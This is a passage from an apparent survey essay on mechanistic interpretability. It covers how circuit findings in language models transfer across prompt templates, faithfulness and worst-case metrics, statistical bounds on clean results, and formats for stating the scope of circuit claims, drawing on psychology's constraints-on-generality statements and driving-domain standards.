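Across 136 pairs of variants in three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. If we count each direction separately, 172 of 272 transfers (63%) succeeded. In one large failure, a Qwen2.5-7B circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Because one-way transfer was the most common result, a successful test of A's circuit on B shouldn't count as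 evidence that B's circuit works on A.

Putting every template into the discovery set doesn't solve the problem, because a high score on varied prompts shows that the components are enough for all of them, but not that the model handles them all in the same way. Rai and colleagues deliberately searched for one circuit on a mixture of half sums and half questions about the contents of boxes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for sums scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes scored 0.12 on sums. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on boxes. Since 98% of the mixture circuit's connections also appeared in at least one of the single-task circuits, it seems to have combined two mechanisms.

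Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied GPT-2 small on prompts about singular and plural verbs in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. The prompts fell into two groups of templates, and the circuits for the two groups shared almost no connections. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. They recommend testing claims about task circuits by varying the template.

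Overlap between two circuits' connections is weak evidence that a circuit will work on a new template. In Rai and colleagues' study, the median overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. Researchers therefore need to run the circuit on the new template instead of comparing lists of connections.

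Researchers who test a circuit on a new format should also report how well the full model does on that format. If the circuit doesn't carry over, the model may be unable to do the task in that format, and the full model's score shows whether it can. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) takes the circuit that models use for sums written in digits and measures whether they also use it for sums written in words. Models that didn't reuse the circuit almost always failed on the sums in words, while models that reused it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* automates part of this testing by trying a circuit on a related task without searching for a new circuit.

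### Changing one property at a time

A new template usually changes the length, grammar and word order together, so when a circuit fails on one, any of these changes could be the cause. Yao and colleagues separated these changes in their study of prompts like "The keys to the cabinet". For the final version of Pythia-1b, they built a circuit from 18 neurons and one attention head, 13.7, then altered the prompts in six ways.

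Their test takes two sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. It runs the model on one sentence but gives the circuit the activations from the other. If the circuit carries the information about number, the model should now prefer the other verb form. The gap G is the log probability of the original verb form minus that of the other form:

sufficiency = (G before the swap − G after the swap) / (G before the swap − G on the other sentence)

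For the unaltered prompts, the three gaps are 3.48, −2.30 and −3.48, which gives 5.78 / 6.96, or 83%. Each row of the table gives results for 192 sentence pairs.

| Change | Example | G before | G after | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The guard near the doctors | 3.48 | −2.30 | 83% |
| Adjective before the subject | The tall guard near the doctors | 3.26 | −2.18 | 83% |
| Adjective before the other noun | The guard near the tall doctors | 3.08 | −2.34 | 86% |
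| Opening word | Apparently, the guard near the doctors | 3.00 | −1.88 | 81% |
| Opening phrase | At the office, the guard near the doctors | 4.33 | −3.02 | 85% |
| Two adjectives before the other noun | The guard near the respected senior doctors | 3.11 | −2.43 | 88% |
| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | 3.70 | +0.56 | 42% |

The full model still performs well on prompts with the adverb, and its gap of 3.70 is larger than on the unaltered prompts. But swapping the circuit's activations no longer reverses the preference, so more than half of the effect must come from elsewhere in the model.

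The other rows help explain why. An opening phrase moves every later token, and two extra adjectives put more distance between subject and verb, but neither hurts the circuit. Only the adverb changes the kind of word right before the verb. Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuit's last neurons may work only after a noun phrase, and propose searching for the neurons that take over after an adverb.

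A sample of natural text would probably not have revealed this problem. The circuit scored 82% on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, but none of them has a word like "often" just before the verb. Tests with new vocabulary (82% with 13 new subjects, 85% with 36 new verbs) and with relative clauses (80% and 89%) didn't reveal it either. The results support a claim about verbs that directly follow a noun phrase, which is narrower than "subject–verb agreement" but still covers a great deal of English.

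### A faithfulness of 2.586

The explanation can suggest which property to change. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small completes the Mary-and-John sentences by finding the names, discarding the repeated one and giving the one that's left. If both names are repeated, this procedure gives no answer. Wang and colleagues tested only the full model on such prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit too. They ran 200 prompts with "Mary was happy" inserted before the last clause, and 200 with "Mary sat on a bench" inserted as well.

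| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Recipient's name given twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Recipient's name given three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The full model finds the altered prompts harder, as one would expect. The circuit hardly does, even though they were designed to defeat it.

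The ablation produces these high scores. The circuit is a set of heads at particular tokens, and the heads that detect repeated names belong to it only at the second "John". At every other token, the test replaces their activations with averages. In the full model, these heads also react to the second "Mary". Head 8.6, which helps suppress the repeated name, then divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names, and the model's prediction becomes less confident. In the isolated circuit, averaging removes the signal about "Mary", so head 8.6 attends more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary". The circuit therefore suppresses "John" and gives the right answer.

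The test therefore gives the circuit help that the model doesn't get. The researcher has to know that John is the giver to decide which tokens to keep. This does no harm on the original prompts, where John is the only repeated name. Nainani and colleagues call the effect "S2 hacking", where S2 stands for the giver's second mention.

They then looked for the circuits that the model really uses on the new prompts. All 26 heads turned up again. When Mary's name appeared twice, the circuit needed ten more connections in addition to the original 110, to carry information from her second mention, and its faithfulness was 0.765. When her name appeared three times, it needed twenty more, and the faithfulness was 0.79. (The paper's table prints 0.778, but its logit differences of 0.974 and 1.227 give 0.79.)

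Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. The second search supports this as a claim about components, because the heads that handle the original prompts also handle prompts in which the recipient's name is repeated. The table supports a different claim, that the original circuit with its 110 connections is no longer faithful to the model on those prompts. The paper makes both claims, and they don't conflict. But it would be wrong to infer from the circuit's high scores that the model solves the harder prompts the way the circuit does, because the model does much worse on them than the circuit.

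An author could report that the 26 heads are reused when the recipient's name is repeated, and that such prompts lie outside the input domain of the 110-connection circuit. According to Rai and colleagues, researchers generally accept a circuit if its faithfulness is at least 80%. Anyone applying that rule here would accept the original circuit, which scores 2.586, and reject the better one, which scores 0.79. Measuring each score's distance from 1 avoids this problem, since the original circuit is 1.586 away and the better one is 0.21 away.

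### Searching for the worst inputs

Both studies so far tested changes the researchers had thought of. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) instead ran many ordinary prompts and looked at those with the worst results. It tested three published circuits: the one for the Mary-and-John sentences, one for documenting Python functions, and one for completing years, as in "lasted from the year 1694 to 16".

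They measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and the circuit's, which is 0 when the two match. If the model is nearly certain of a name, a divergence of 7 means the circuit gives that name a probability of roughly e⁻⁷, or less than one in a thousand. They used resample ablation and sampled a million pairs for each circuit, each with a test prompt and a reference prompt. In the results below, the two prompts in a pair match as they did in the original datasets.

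| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Mary and John | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python functions | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

The most likely answers from the circuit for years were acceptable even in its ten worst cases. The Mary-and-John circuit also looks fairly good on average, but in its worst cases it fails completely on ordinary sentences. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model answers "Stephen", but the circuit answers "Jacob" with great confidence. The circuit names the giver in all ten worst cases the paper lists for these matched pairs.

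A list of worst cases is most useful if it has a pattern. Eight of those ten sentences are about a kiss, a necklace or a ring. These are three of the eight objects in the dataset, so about four such sentences would be expected by chance. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all their prompts by object, "kiss" and "necklace" again had especially bad results. They speculate that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. The three-step explanation of the task does not depend on the object.

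The reference prompt can also cause the failure. When the researchers allowed any pairing of test and reference prompts, the mean for the Mary-and-John circuit rose from 0.59 to 5.15. For Python functions, seven of the ten worst pairs shared a reference prompt with an argument called "file", and the circuit usually predicted "file". A paper should therefore list the worst pairs, not only the worst test prompts.

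A search like this finds failures but doesn't show how common they are. Ten extreme cases out of a million may also suggest a pattern by chance, so researchers should check any pattern on newly sampled prompts before they include it in a scope statement.

### Looking at single prompts

Faithfulness on a single prompt can reach the extreme values that Miller and colleagues found, because the model's own score may be close to zero. Wu and colleagues argue that such values are mostly harmless. On one of their prompts, the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 connections and rose to around 80 for a larger circuit, even though a larger circuit should be closer to the model.

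They checked this by also looking at the plain difference between circuit and model. The ratio was worst on prompts where the model's effect was small, but the difference tended to be larger where the effect was large. For example, if the model scores 4 on one prompt and the circuit scores 3, the ratio is off by 25% and the difference is 1. If the model scores 0.05 on another prompt and the circuit scores 0.25, the ratio is off by 400%, but the difference is only 0.2. Reporting both numbers for each prompt lets readers recognize cases like the second one.

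But a small difference can matter. If the model scores −0.05 and the circuit 0.15, the difference is again 0.2, but the model picks the wrong name and the circuit picks the right one.

### Including the model's mistakes

Researchers often remove prompts that the model gets wrong, as Franco and colleagues did. Even when the mistakes stay in, they are usually too rare to affect an average. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the mistakes separately. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 Mary-and-John prompts. The researchers measured how often a circuit makes the same choice as the model, both on those 884 prompts and on a sample of 10,000 that the model got right.

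With mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit agreed with the model 99.5% of the time when the model was right but only 15.2% of the time when it was wrong. Since there are only two names to choose from, the circuit gave the right answer on the other 84.8% of the model's mistakes. Its faithfulness was 0.956. Its overall agreement is about 98.8% when weighted by how common the two kinds of prompt are, so nobody would notice the problem from the average. Three circuits from automatic searches agreed with the model 97.3–99.1% of the time when it was right and 11.4–41.7% of the time when it was wrong.

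The model's uncertainty can't explain much of the gap between right answers and mistakes here, even though a small disturbance could reverse an answer the model is unsure of. Zhang and colleagues paired 805 of the mistakes with right answers on which the model was about equally unsure. The original circuit still matched 94.9% of these right answers and 14.8% of the mistakes. Uncertainty did explain a good part of the gap in some multiple-choice science tasks.

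The rarity of wrong answers doesn't fully explain the gap either. In one of the science tasks, the model gave wrong answers to 38.4% of the prompts used to find the circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. One circuit for Python functions, however, reproduced wrong answers slightly more often than right ones (69.4% against 65.6%).

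Zhang and colleagues searched for heads missing from the Mary-and-John circuit, using 60,000 prompts, of which the model got 640 wrong. They made 63 additions, each a head at a particular token, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on the mistakes and fell from 99.34% to 98.93% on the right answers. Random additions of the same kind reached at most 41.3% agreement on the mistakes. Shifting the circuit's output towards the repeated name, until it agreed with equally many right answers, reached 20.4% on the mistakes.

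The larger circuit reproduced 137 mistakes that the original had missed. When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with information from the word "snack", the circuit returned to the right name in 107 of those cases. The worst-case search, which used a different method, had also implicated the object. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that what John gives affects which name GPT-2 small chooses, and a circuit found and scored on averages leaves this effect out.

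Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on right and wrong answers separately, along with the number of prompts in each group, the circuit's size and the ablation used. Mistakes can be too rare for this to be practical. At an error rate of 0.884%, a model makes about nine mistakes per thousand prompts, so collecting 200 takes about 23,000 prompts. Zhang and colleagues left out two benchmark tasks because the models had made only five and seven mistakes on them. Researchers who can't collect enough mistakes can still limit their claim to prompts the model gets right.

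### How much a clean result permits

Suppose that an explanation passes on all of 300 prompts, drawn independently from the prompt distribution D. If it actually fails on a share p of D, the chance of 300 passes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

With 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same answer. The bound applies to further prompts drawn from D, and so built from the same templates.

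For a claim about new wordings, we have to count templates instead of prompts. If a circuit passes on all 15 of Wang and colleagues' templates, the same formula gives 1 − 0.05^(1/15) = 0.18, so up to 18% of templates could still fail. This figure is optimistic because it treats the 15 as a random sample of all the templates in the claim's domain, which they are not.

| Templates tested, all passed | Share of templates that could still fail (95% confidence) |
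|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Holding out three templates is therefore useful for catching a bad failure, but it is a poor basis for a general claim. The same arithmetic applies to worst cases. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that the highest divergence among 59 independent samples has a 95% probability of being at least as large as the true 95th percentile. They also warn that the million pairs in their main experiment, formed by combining 1,000 test prompts with 1,000 reference prompts, are not a million independent samples. They suggest cautiously counting them as 1,000.

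Averages over several templates need a similar correction. Take 30 groups of 100 prompts, like Franco and colleagues' 15 templates in two name orders. Prompts in a group share a wording, so their scores are probably correlated. Let ρ be the correlation between two scores from the same group and σ² the variance of a single score. The variance of a sum of 100 scores is 100σ² plus ρσ² for each of the 100 × 99 ordered pairs. Dividing by 100² gives the variance of the group's average:

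(σ² / 100) × (1 + 99ρ)

If the scores were independent, the variance of the mean of 100 scores would be σ² / 100. A correlation of ρ between scores from the same template multiplies that variance by 1 + 99ρ. If ρ is 0.3, the factor is 30.7, and the 3,000 prompts carry as much information about the average over all such templates as about 98 independent prompts (3,000 / 30.7).

The value of 0.3 for ρ is an assumption. If ρ were 0.05, the same prompts would be equivalent to about 504 independent prompts. Researchers can estimate ρ from their own data if they record each prompt's score and template. The calculation also assumes that the 30 groups are unrelated, but two name orders of the same sentence are probably related, so the true figure may be lower.

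With a correlation of 0.3, adding more prompts to each group hardly helps. Ten prompts in each of 30 groups, or 300 in all, give about as much information as 81 independent prompts, and adding more to those groups can never raise that above 100. If the researchers wrote more templates and spread the same 3,000 prompts over 60 groups, the prompts would give about as much information as 191 independent ones.

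## Published formats for stating scope and coverage

Authors who know where their claim fails need somewhere to report it. Readers of circuit papers often have to piece together the tested conditions from the methods section, the appendices and remarks about limitations. A few proposals would collect these conditions in one place. The proposals are easiest to compare when applied to the same claim: "In GPT-2 small, a circuit of 26 attention heads identifies the indirect object."

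### The scope honesty format

Mechanistic Validity is a website that sets out criteria for judging claims about circuits. Under one of them, Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion V5 — Scope Honesty*, a verdict on a claim must not silently go beyond the conditions of the evidence. The page lists typical overclaims, such as describing a finding on 15 indirect-object templates as "The IOI mechanism". Every verdict has to include a statement with four fields:

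1. Model: its name and size.
2. Task: the name of the task and the prompt distribution.
3. Evidence conditions: the ablation methods, the number of prompts, the seeds and the checkpoints.
4. Not tested: the dimensions that nobody has investigated yet.

For the 26-head claim, the statement could read:

> This claim covers a circuit in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters, 12 layers) for indirect object identification. The tests used 15 templates, in two name orders, with 100 one-token English first names. The evidence comes from mean ablation of the heads outside the circuit, using only the model's final weights. The tests did not cover other templates, longer names, sentences that repeat both names, or other models.

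This is much better than the bare claim and takes only a few lines. But "mean ablation" doesn't specify the reference sentences or the averaging method. This gap doesn't show in the page's example, which uses zero ablation and so needs no reference inputs. The format also has no field for the metric or the context length. It is unclear whether the "3 seeds" in the example control the choice of prompts or something else.

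The main pages of Mechanistic Validity list no author, and no published paper outside the site seems to use its format. The taxonomy page lists its last update as 16 May 2026, so others have had little time to adopt the format. The site's *Case Study* applies its criteria to Wang and colleagues' circuit and rates the causal evidence "causally suggestive", the second lowest of the site's five verdicts.

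The site also uses "scope honesty" for two different tests. The criterion page is about models, tasks and prompts. Elsewhere, Mechanistic Validity defines the term by the level of the claim, meaning whether it names the parts involved, describes the procedure they carry out or identifies the problem that the model solves. A claim passes this second test if its level is no higher than its weakest evidence supports. A sentence can pass one test and fail the other. For example, "On these 15 templates, GPT-2 small finds the repeated name and discards it" restricts the inputs properly, but it describes a procedure, so it would fail the second test if the only evidence were that ablating certain heads hurts performance.

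A scope statement takes little time to write, though researchers who are still exploring may object that any form slows them down. For an informal post, "one prompt, Gemma-2 2B base model, nothing else tested" is enough. Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* also requires authors to name the level of each main quantitative claim before they collect the evidence. This rule is harder to defend, because someone looking through a model's activations often doesn't know what kind of claim will result. It would make more sense to apply the rule only to the later experiment meant to confirm the finding.

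### Which circuit, and compared how

The scope honesty format assumes that readers know what "the circuit" is. Sheng and Fu tested how much depends on that assumption. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logic proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A typical problem is to prove "p and q" from separate proofs of p and of q. The proof rules are fixed and only the names and distractors vary, so differences between circuits are easier to trace to the researchers' choices.

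Each model has 1,024 attention heads. To compare an ordinary model with one that has 75% of its weights set to zero, Sheng and Fu counted the circuit's connections through each head and took the ten heads with the highest counts in each model. The two sets had a Jaccard index of 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had equal counts, and the software broke ties by head number. With ties broken at random, the Jaccard index fell to 0.028, or roughly half a shared head out of ten.

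If all 1,024 heads had the same count, picking ten in numerical order would select the same heads in any two models. The overlap would be perfect even though the counts contained no information. Picking ten at random in each model would give an overlap index of about 0.005.

Sheng and Fu also ablated each head separately and ranked the heads by how much this changed the model's loss. By this ranking, the two models' top ten heads had an index of 0.006, which is close to chance. This check used a different training run, so it isn't an exact repeat. The models may still go through similar steps with different heads. In one example they traced in detail, the coarse route through the network was the same but the components along it differed.

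Whether an overlap is high also depends on the overlap expected by chance. For groups of connections, the overlap between the two models was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for random groups drawn in proportion to their scores. When the researchers extracted a circuit from the same sparse model twice, the overlap was 0.78–0.80, but random selection gave 0.75–0.77. A fixed stability threshold, such as Méloux and colleagues' 0.8, can therefore mean very little without a random baseline for that comparison.

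The choice of extraction method affected conclusions about size too. Sheng and Fu compared models whose reinforcement learning had started from earlier training on single-rule proofs only, on multi-rule proofs only, or on a curriculum that began with single-rule proofs and then added the others. The curriculum models had the smallest circuits when the extraction method searched for a compact set of components that preserves the prediction. Another method ranks the components and keeps enough of them to hold the loss within a fixed limit. With this method, the curriculum models had the largest circuits at the strictest limit and the second largest at the four looser limits. Whether "curriculum training produces simpler circuits" is true could therefore depend on the extraction method, which an abstract is unlikely to mention.

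Sheng and Fu recommend that circuit studies state:

- which graph of components they report;
- the extraction rule and the pruning threshold;
- the rules for scoring components and breaking ties;
- the random baseline;
- whether the graph treats a head's query and key (the parts that determine where it attends) as one node or two;
- the level of the comparison, such as heads or connections;
- any boundary tests and negative controls.

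For the 26-head claim, the first item would require the authors to add that the heads belong to the circuit only at particular tokens and that every MLP stays on. They would also have to list the heads separately from the 110 connections among them, which matters because only the heads carry over to sentences that repeat the recipient's name.

Only the last item deals with inputs, and Sheng and Fu's boundary tests show why they included it. The curriculum models trained with reinforcement learning solved 95.79% of problems from the usual generator, but only 0.51% with a different arrangement of distractors, 1.30% with new labels, 2.92% with the goal placed first and 0.42% with deeper proofs. Sheng and Fu therefore limit their circuit findings to problems from that generator. A scope statement would probably have described all of these problems as "Lean tactic prediction".

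The negative control kept components from the wrong single-rule circuits. In the sparse model, the right components preserved 92% of the predictions on multi-rule proofs, compared with 72% for the wrong ones and 33% for random ones. Much of each circuit therefore seems to deal with the format that all the problems share. Given only the 92% figure, readers might have attributed all of it to the particular proof rules.

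### Constraints on generality in psychology

Psychologists had a similar problem earlier, because they often test undergraduates at one university and write as if the result applied to everyone. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, proposed that every empirical paper include a statement of the populations to which its findings should extend. The method section already describes where the sample came from, such as one university's volunteer pool. The new statement adds the wider target population and the reason for thinking the sample represents it.

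The Constraints on Generality statement proposed by Simons, Shoda and Lindsay covers participants, materials, procedures and historical context. In a circuit paper, these would roughly be the models, the prompts, the ablation and the training checkpoint. The reason for the stated scope can be direct evidence or theory, but Simons, Shoda and Lindsay want readers to treat a claim that rests only on theory as not yet supported.

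One of their examples concerns bridge players who remembered their past results accurately but still predicted better results than they got. The statement extends this finding to other games of skill with regular opponents, because researchers had seen similar overconfidence in many kinds of people and tasks. It adds that the combination of optimism and accurate memory may occur only in games with some luck. It also describes the players and setting a replication would need.

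A statement of this kind for the 26-head claim could read:

> The heads should work the same way in other English sentences where "and" joins two names, one of those names is repeated as the subject, and the text stops just before the recipient. The 15 templates vary the verbs and openings but share these features. Replacing "and" with another word may change how the heads find the repeated name. The explanation doesn't cover sentences where both names occur twice.

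Unlike the scope honesty statement, this format includes a prediction about untested sentences. If the circuit fails on a sixteenth template with the same features, the claim was wrong. The same failure would not contradict a scope honesty statement that listed new templates as untested.

The list of untested conditions could go on indefinitely, so Simons, Shoda and Lindsay give a rule for which ones to include. Authors should mention boundaries they know of, unless almost every reader would find them obvious. They should also mention conditions closely tied to the subject of the study, and those that experts would consider important, even without evidence that they matter. A standard closing sentence covers the rest by stating that the authors have no reason to believe that the results depend on other characteristics. For circuits, the conditions experts consider important would now include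 the template, the name order, the reference inputs and the checkpoint, since published experiments have shown that each can change the result. Details such as the colour of the basketball that Jack gives to Kelly can be left out unless there is a reason to think they matter.

The standard sentence also makes the form easy to fill in mechanically. *Generalizability is not optional* tested whether people are less generous to those who are socially distant from them, and found no evidence of this in rural Bangladesh and Indonesia. The result surprised the researchers, who wrote that they could only speculate about when it would replicate. Yet their statement uses the formula "no reason to believe" for both the participants and the materials, even though a surprising result is some reason to suspect that an unlisted condition matters. They do add a reservation about the lottery in their procedure.

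If an author could paste an entry unchanged into an unrelated paper, readers learn nothing about this paper from it. "More models should be tested" fails this check, while "the heads may not find the repeated name after 'alongside'" passes because somebody could test it and find it wrong.

In psychology, the journal Psychological Science already referred authors to the proposal in its *2019 Submission Guidelines*. The 2024 version, *Manuscript Structure, Style, and Content Guidelines*, requires the discussion section to consider constraints on generality but sets no fixed form. *Diversity, Openness, and Generality in Practice* examined 728 of the journal's empirical articles from 2019 to 2024. Authors became more restrained in their conclusions, but the places and cultures they sampled became only slightly more diverse, and many papers still left out basic facts about the participants. Sample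 sizes and their justification also improved in those years, so the restraint may come from a general change in standards rather than from the statements. It is reasonable to expect a similar result in interpretability, where papers would describe their narrow prompt sets better but not widen them much.

Authors may also fear that a modest claim is harder to publish. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay argue that journals should require the statement from everyone, so that nobody is put at a disadvantage by being honest. An individual author can't arrange that, but Simons and colleagues add that a clear statement also protects its author, because a result that fails outside the stated population no longer looks like a failed replication.

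The table compares what the three formats require.

| Item | Scope honesty | Circuit extraction practice | Constraints on generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested prompts | Yes | Not listed | In the method section |
| Model variant | Name, size, checkpoints | Not listed | Would count as participants |
| Reference inputs | Only the ablation method | Not listed separately | Would count as procedures |
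| Context length | Not listed | Not listed | Only if it might matter |
| Exact circuit | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Wider inputs the claim should hold for | No | No | Yes, with reasons |
| Limits | Untested dimensions | Boundary tests | Known and suspected limits |

### Coverage and precision

All three formats describe the domain in words, so readers can't tell how much of the text they care about falls inside it. Two numbers would help:

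coverage = P(x is in the domain)

precision = P(the claim holds for x, given that x is in the domain)

Here x is an input drawn from a named population. (Precision here is a property of the claim, not of a feature used as a detector.) The claim also needs a rule for when it holds on a single input, since average faithfulness doesn't provide one. For a circuit, the rule could be that the circuit and the full model choose the same name.

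Suppose a researcher collects 10,000 sentences from web text in which the next word is a recipient's name, and tests the 26-head circuit on all of them. The counts are invented.

| Stated domain | Sentences in the domain | Claim holds | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits one of the 15 templates | 40 | 39 | 0.4% | 97.5% |
| "And" joins two names, and one name returns | 500 | 450 | 5% | 90% |
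| Any sentence in the collection | 10,000 | 5,500 | 100% | 55% |

All three rows are true of the same circuit. A wider domain usually lowers precision, and authors can choose any row as long as they report both numbers. The claim "a circuit of 26 attention heads identifies the indirect object" sounds like the last row, but the evidence for it comes from the first.

The 97.5% is also uncertain because only 40 sentences fit the templates, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 99.9%. The researcher could generate thousands more sentences from the templates, but the result would then apply to the generator's mix of sentences, which may differ from the mix on the web.

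These definitions follow work on explaining classifiers without examining their internals. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a single prediction with a rule under which the model almost always makes that same prediction. For example, a model might rate nearly every review containing both "not" and "bad" as positive. The method searches for rules that meet a minimum precision, such as 95%, and prefers the one with the highest coverage. It estimates precision on altered versions of the input, such as sentences with some words replaced, so the estimate depends on how the input is altered. Anyone can check whether a new sentence satisfies the rule without knowing how the model works.

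Users should also be able to tell whether a circuit's scope statement covers a new input, but not all scope statements allow this. If Wang and colleagues had limited their claim to prompts that the model gets right, coverage of the prompt distribution would be 99.1% and precision 99.5%, by Zhang and colleagues' figures. But a user would need to know the right answer already to tell whether a new prompt is in the domain. The claim would also exclude the model's mistakes, which may be the cases that matter in a safety monitor.

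Mechanistic Validity defines a "coverage ratio" as the number of tested cases where the claim holds divided by the number of tested cases. This is the same as precision. It would be 97.5% in the first row of the table, which a reader might easily take to mean that the claim covers nearly all sentences of this kind.

The site's main example also misuses the 76.9% figure from McDougall and colleagues' study of head 10.7 by treating the other 23.1% as cases in which the head does something other than copy suppression. The 76.9% is a share of the head's average effect on the model's predictions over web text. It would be the same if the mechanism explained 76.9% of the effect on every passage, or all of it on some passages and none on others, so authors who want to report precision have to count cases instead.

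Coverage can be measured on any population of prompts that the authors name and others can sample, such as a public web corpus, a benchmark or a company's traffic in a particular month. It doesn't have to be the natural population of prompts, which nobody knows, because people use language models for code, homework, legal letters and much else, and the mix changes every month. Reporting coverage for two very different populations shows how much the number depends on the choice.

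Even a search that finds no matching inputs gives a useful upper bound on coverage. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen passages from a corpus fits the templates, coverage is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Authors who can't sample any relevant population can report precision alone and write that they haven't measured coverage, so that readers don't assume it is high.

### Proofs over an input domain

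The strictest way to state a domain is to make it the hypothesis of a theorem, which says that the model behaves in a specified way on every input in the domain. If the domain is finite and small enough, running the model on every input proves the theorem. In effect, ronakrm's exhaustive run did this for GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John sentences. The result is exact for those sentences, but it required no understanding of the model and doesn't extend to any other sentence.

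*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of a model's internals to shorten proofs of lower bounds on the model's accuracy. The models are small transformers that find the largest number in a short list. The theorems have the form "on inputs drawn from the distribution D, the model's accuracy is at least b", and a program computes b from the model's weights.

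An invented toy version shows how this can work. The model sees four numbers from 0 to 63. Its single attention head gives each number a score that doesn't depend on its position. The head converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average what the numbers contribute to each possible answer. According to the explanation, the head attends to the largest number and copies it. A program checks three facts in the model's weights:

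1. If one number is at least 3 larger than another, its attention score is at least 5 higher.
2. Each number's contribution favours that number over every other answer by at least 10.
3. No number's contribution favours one answer over another by more than 20.

Suppose that the other three numbers are all at least 3 below the largest. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so the largest number gets a weight of at least 1 / (1 + 3e⁻⁵), or 0.98. The right answer then beats every other by at least

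0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4

so the model must be right. Repeats of the largest number only help. The program makes about 10,000 comparisons, whereas running the model on every list would take 64⁴, or 16.8 million, runs.

The proof also determines the input domain, which consists of lists in which every number either equals the largest or is at least 3 below it. If all lists are equally likely, this domain has a coverage of 88%, and the precision inside it is exactly 100%. The proof doesn't cover the remaining lists, so the guaranteed accuracy is 88%, even if the model never makes a mistake.

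Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on models from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was that small errors accumulated without any structure that a proof could use. In the toy version, the allowance of 0.02 × 20 is one such error. A single error is harmless, but a twelve-layer model would add new ones at every layer, and they could soon use up the guaranteed margin.

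A weak bound doesn't show that the explanation is wrong, since the proof may have allowed for larger errors than actually occur. The theorem is about the model's accuracy, and the mechanism appears only in the proof. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) addresses the explanation more directly, with a set of axioms that a mechanistic interpretation has to satisfy. The idea comes from abstract interpretation, a way of analysing computer programs through approximate descriptions of what they do.

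For language models, even writing down the hypothesis is hard, because it must formally define which inputs it covers. The 15 templates with their printed word lists could serve as a hypothesis, and so could a set of inputs that a short program recognizes. No formal definition settles which sentences count as "English sentences with an indirect object", so that phrase can't serve as one. Even authors who prove nothing can test their wording by asking whether someone could write a program that decides if an input is in the domain. If nobody could, two careful readers may disagree about what the paper claims.

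## What operational design domains offer

A self-driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is meant for. ASAM, an association that develops vehicle-testing standards, gives the example of a motorway system meant for divided four-lane motorways in dry conditions. Engineers need a domain that a program can check, because the vehicle has to detect conditions it can't handle.

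The usual definition of an operational design domain comes from SAE J3016, a standard that sorts driving automation into six levels and whose current version dates from 2021. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) quotes an earlier edition, which defines the domain as the operating conditions that engineers specifically designed a driving system or feature for. These include limits on place, time of day and environment, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

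Khastgir (2020) turned this definition into a list of attributes for BSI, the British standards body, in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (PAS 1883). The list informed the international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), which is still in its first edition. BSI withdrew the 2020 list in March 2025, and *PAS 1883:2025* (BSI, 2025) is now a guide to applying ISO 34503. The 2020 edition remains useful for its worked examples.

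These documents are all about systems and their components, so they apply to a claim about a circuit only by analogy. The analogy works well for some parts of a scope statement and badly for others.

### Three domains for one vehicle

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the conditions where the vehicle will drive, and from the current operational domain, which is the conditions around the vehicle right now. For an interpretability claim, the ODD corresponds to the input domain, the target operational domain to the relied-on inputs, and the current operational domain to the single input to which someone is applying the claim.

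According to ISO, no practical ODD will cover everything that happens in the target domain. The standard therefore calls for an objective boundary between the two and a fallback for when the vehicle crosses it. A scope statement for an interpretability claim can at least provide such a boundary.

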